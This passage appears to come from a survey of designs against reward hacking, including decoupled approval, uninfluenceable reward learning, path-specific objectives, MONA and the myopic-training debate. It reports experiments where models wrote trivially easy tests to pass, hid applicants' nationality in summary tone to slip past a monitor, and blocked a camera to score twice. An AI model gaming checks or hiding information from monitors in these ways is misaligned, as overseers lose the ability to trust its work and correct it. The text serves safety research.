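In the first row, the original learner already knew the mother's answer but walked over to hear it, because only a spoken answer could settle its objective. In the second row, it avoided both parents. Its objective stayed half banker and half doctor until it asked, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. In the third row, it asked the father because he was nearer.

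The repaired learner lost nothing in these tests, but it had an accurate list of the possible worlds and their probabilities. To apply the repair to a chatbot, the trainer would need to know what raters would have said if they had never interacted with it. The trainer could estimate this with the kind of control group used for anchor items.

The trainer also has to define the process in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can change while the learner is running will almost certainly be riggable. A trainer who adopts this design may therefore lose some ability to correct a mistaken objective later.

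### Ignoring chosen paths

A trainer may not need to protect the whole objective if only one route to a higher score is objectionable. For the recommender described earlier, that route is changing users' opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that counts only the score from acceptable paths in a causal diagram.

The method compares each candidate action with a default action. The candidate action has its usual effects along the acceptable paths, while everything else behaves as it would have under the default. The trainer computes the resulting score in a model of the environment.

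Suppose the default is a plain feed that gets 100 clicks this week and 100 next week. A provocative feed gets only 90 this week, but it hardens readers' opinions and gets 130 next week. An ordinary learner chooses the provocative feed because it gets 220 clicks in total, compared with 200 for the plain feed. For next week, the path-specific score instead uses the number of clicks the provocative feed would get from readers whose opinions had developed under the plain feed. If that number is 90, the provocative feed scores 180 and the learner chooses the plain feed.

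The learner now has no incentive to change readers' opinions, but it also has no incentive to avoid changing them. If the provocative feed got 101 clicks a week without any help from changed opinions, the learner would still choose it, and readers' opinions would harden as a side effect.

With this method, the recommender loses any clicks that come from changed opinions, including changes readers would welcome, such as a new interest in astronomy. The method also requires a good causal model, because nobody can observe the opinions readers would have formed from a feed they never saw.

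### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts every path that runs through the learner's later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace those rewards with a judgement that the trainer makes in advance:

Ordinary training: choose the action with the highest immediate reward + expected later rewards

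MONA: choose the action with the highest immediate reward + approval

The approval is the trainer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and the trainer must make it without seeing what the action led to. A TAMER learner is myopic in the same way, but MONA uses myopia to block *multi-step reward hacks*, in which at least two actions are each necessary for the undeserved return.

Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' path test to show that the learner no longer has an incentive to prepare an exploit for later. An action still affects later states, but later rewards no longer count towards its score. The learner still has an incentive to win approval now, which it could do by misleading the trainer.

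MONA was tested in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the program easy to write. This model received a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

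The second environment tested hidden messages. A model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It praised the finances of one Welsh applicant, for whom the correct answer was "accept", but emphasized how little money an English applicant with identical figures had left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not affect its accuracy.

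In the third environment, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Learners that looked further ahead were more likely to find this trick, and the MONA learner did not find it. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the learner had to look more steps ahead to do the task well. At some intermediate numbers of steps, it still performed well without using the trick.

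In the two language tasks, both methods received the same feedback at each step, so the difference in behaviour came from how training assigned credit. Giving a model feedback on every step does not remove its gain from influencing its feedback if training also credits each step with later rewards.

The tests also have weaknesses. The language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. In one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the main results did not change, so the monitor was contributing little to them. In another environment, where two bidders could profit by colluding, ordinary training never settled on collusion, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent.

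### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection disappears if the trainer approves actions by seeing how they turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and using the resulting score as approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone.

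Foresight ratings conflict with Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings, which help when a single answer misleads people and the outcome reveals this. But when a learner can shape the outcome over several steps, rating the outcome rewards the learner for shaping it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend foresight ratings for very capable future systems and would use other methods against errors within a single step.

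They describe a range of ways to produce approval. In the safest, the trainer asks whether an action would help if the trainer were finishing the task personally, but this limits the learner to plans the trainer could carry out. Asking how useful the action would be to the learner allows a wider range of plans, because judging a plan is easier than making one.

A trainer could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, but the forecast might reflect the exploit without revealing it. In the loan task, a trader could spot the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the decision would score well. The trainer would then approve the summary without knowing why the decision was expected to score well.

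How much performance MONA loses depends on how much the trainer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if approval equals the true value of what follows under that policy. If approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation.

A learner trained with MONA by real trainers will miss good strategies that the trainers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go, which experts first took for a blunder. Such a learner would have had little chance of learning that move.

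MONA also does not prevent any exploit that fits within one step. In the programming task, a model could still hard-code the expected answers to its tests. MONA does not help against flattery in a single chatbot answer either, because standard RLHF is already myopic there. The trainer has to choose steps small enough to judge, which gets harder as a learner can do more damage in one step. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

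### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) questions how much safety a trainer gains by making a learner myopic. It argues that myopic training moves the work of predicting consequences from the learner to the trainer. If an assistant sends an email under myopic training, the trainer has to decide immediately whether sending it was wise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer can wait for a reply and score that, and training passes the credit back to the email.

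Defenders of myopic training answer that the trainer should have more foresight than the learner, for instance by using other copies of the model as assistants or by listening to a debate. They concede that the method offers little advantage if the learner is meant to surpass its trainer.

A compromise is to wait for the reply and then score the email on its own. Ngo calls this "semi-myopia" and accepts that it makes manipulation easier. The loan experiment supports that concern, because approval based on outcomes brought the exploit back.

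Ngo also argues that approval can bring in the incentives that myopia was meant to remove. Suppose a trainer approves of anything that helps a robot collect more berries. If controlling more land helps, the trainer's approval will teach the robot to seek land, just as a reward for berries would. The trainer could disapprove once the robot started seizing land, but Ngo argues that a trainer using ordinary rewards could penalize that too.

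Both sides agree that perfect approval could be turned into perfect reward. One way to do it is

reward = approval of the chosen action − highest approval of any available action

The best action then earns zero and every other action earns less. Even a far-sighted learner cannot do better than taking the best action every time, and no circuit can produce a net gain. But with thousands of possible actions, the trainer would struggle to find the highest approval.

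The disagreement is therefore about what happens when feedback is imperfect. Defenders of myopic training argue that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan worthwhile to the learner, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. Knox and Stone's mountain-car results give this some support, because praise that people had given to myopic learners ruined the performance of far-sighted ones. But small errors in approval can still grow, as raters' slight preference for agreement does in Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy.

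Neither side claims that myopic training guarantees a learner that thinks only about the present. A model might acquire long-term goals elsewhere in its training, or learn to plan because its trainer approves of good plans. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith argues that short episodes can encourage long-term goals if the trainer uses them to teach long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA, which removes the reward for multi-step exploits, can't stop a model that pursues them for other reasons.

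Another proposal replaces approval with a score for how closely the learner's actions match what the trainer would have done. The trainer never judges the effects of the learner's actions, so the learner gains nothing by making those effects look good. But to copy a trainer who plans ahead, the learner may have to learn to plan ahead too.

### Comparing the designs

An asterisk marks designs with evidence only from small environments.

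| Design | Loops it stops | Loops it leaves | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval* | Actions that corrupt all feedback equally | Actions that raise their own score in particular, including flattery | Little in the 3D room, but the trainer must judge actions that nobody took |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning* | Steering the choice of objective | Errors in the default process or in the learner's model of the world | None in the grid, but people have less freedom to change the objective later |
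| Path-specific objectives | Gains through paths that the trainer has excluded | Paths that the trainer missed, and harmful side effects | Any useful gains through the excluded paths |
| MONA* | Exploits that need several steps | Exploits within one step, and misleading the trainer who approves | Good strategies that the trainer cannot foresee |
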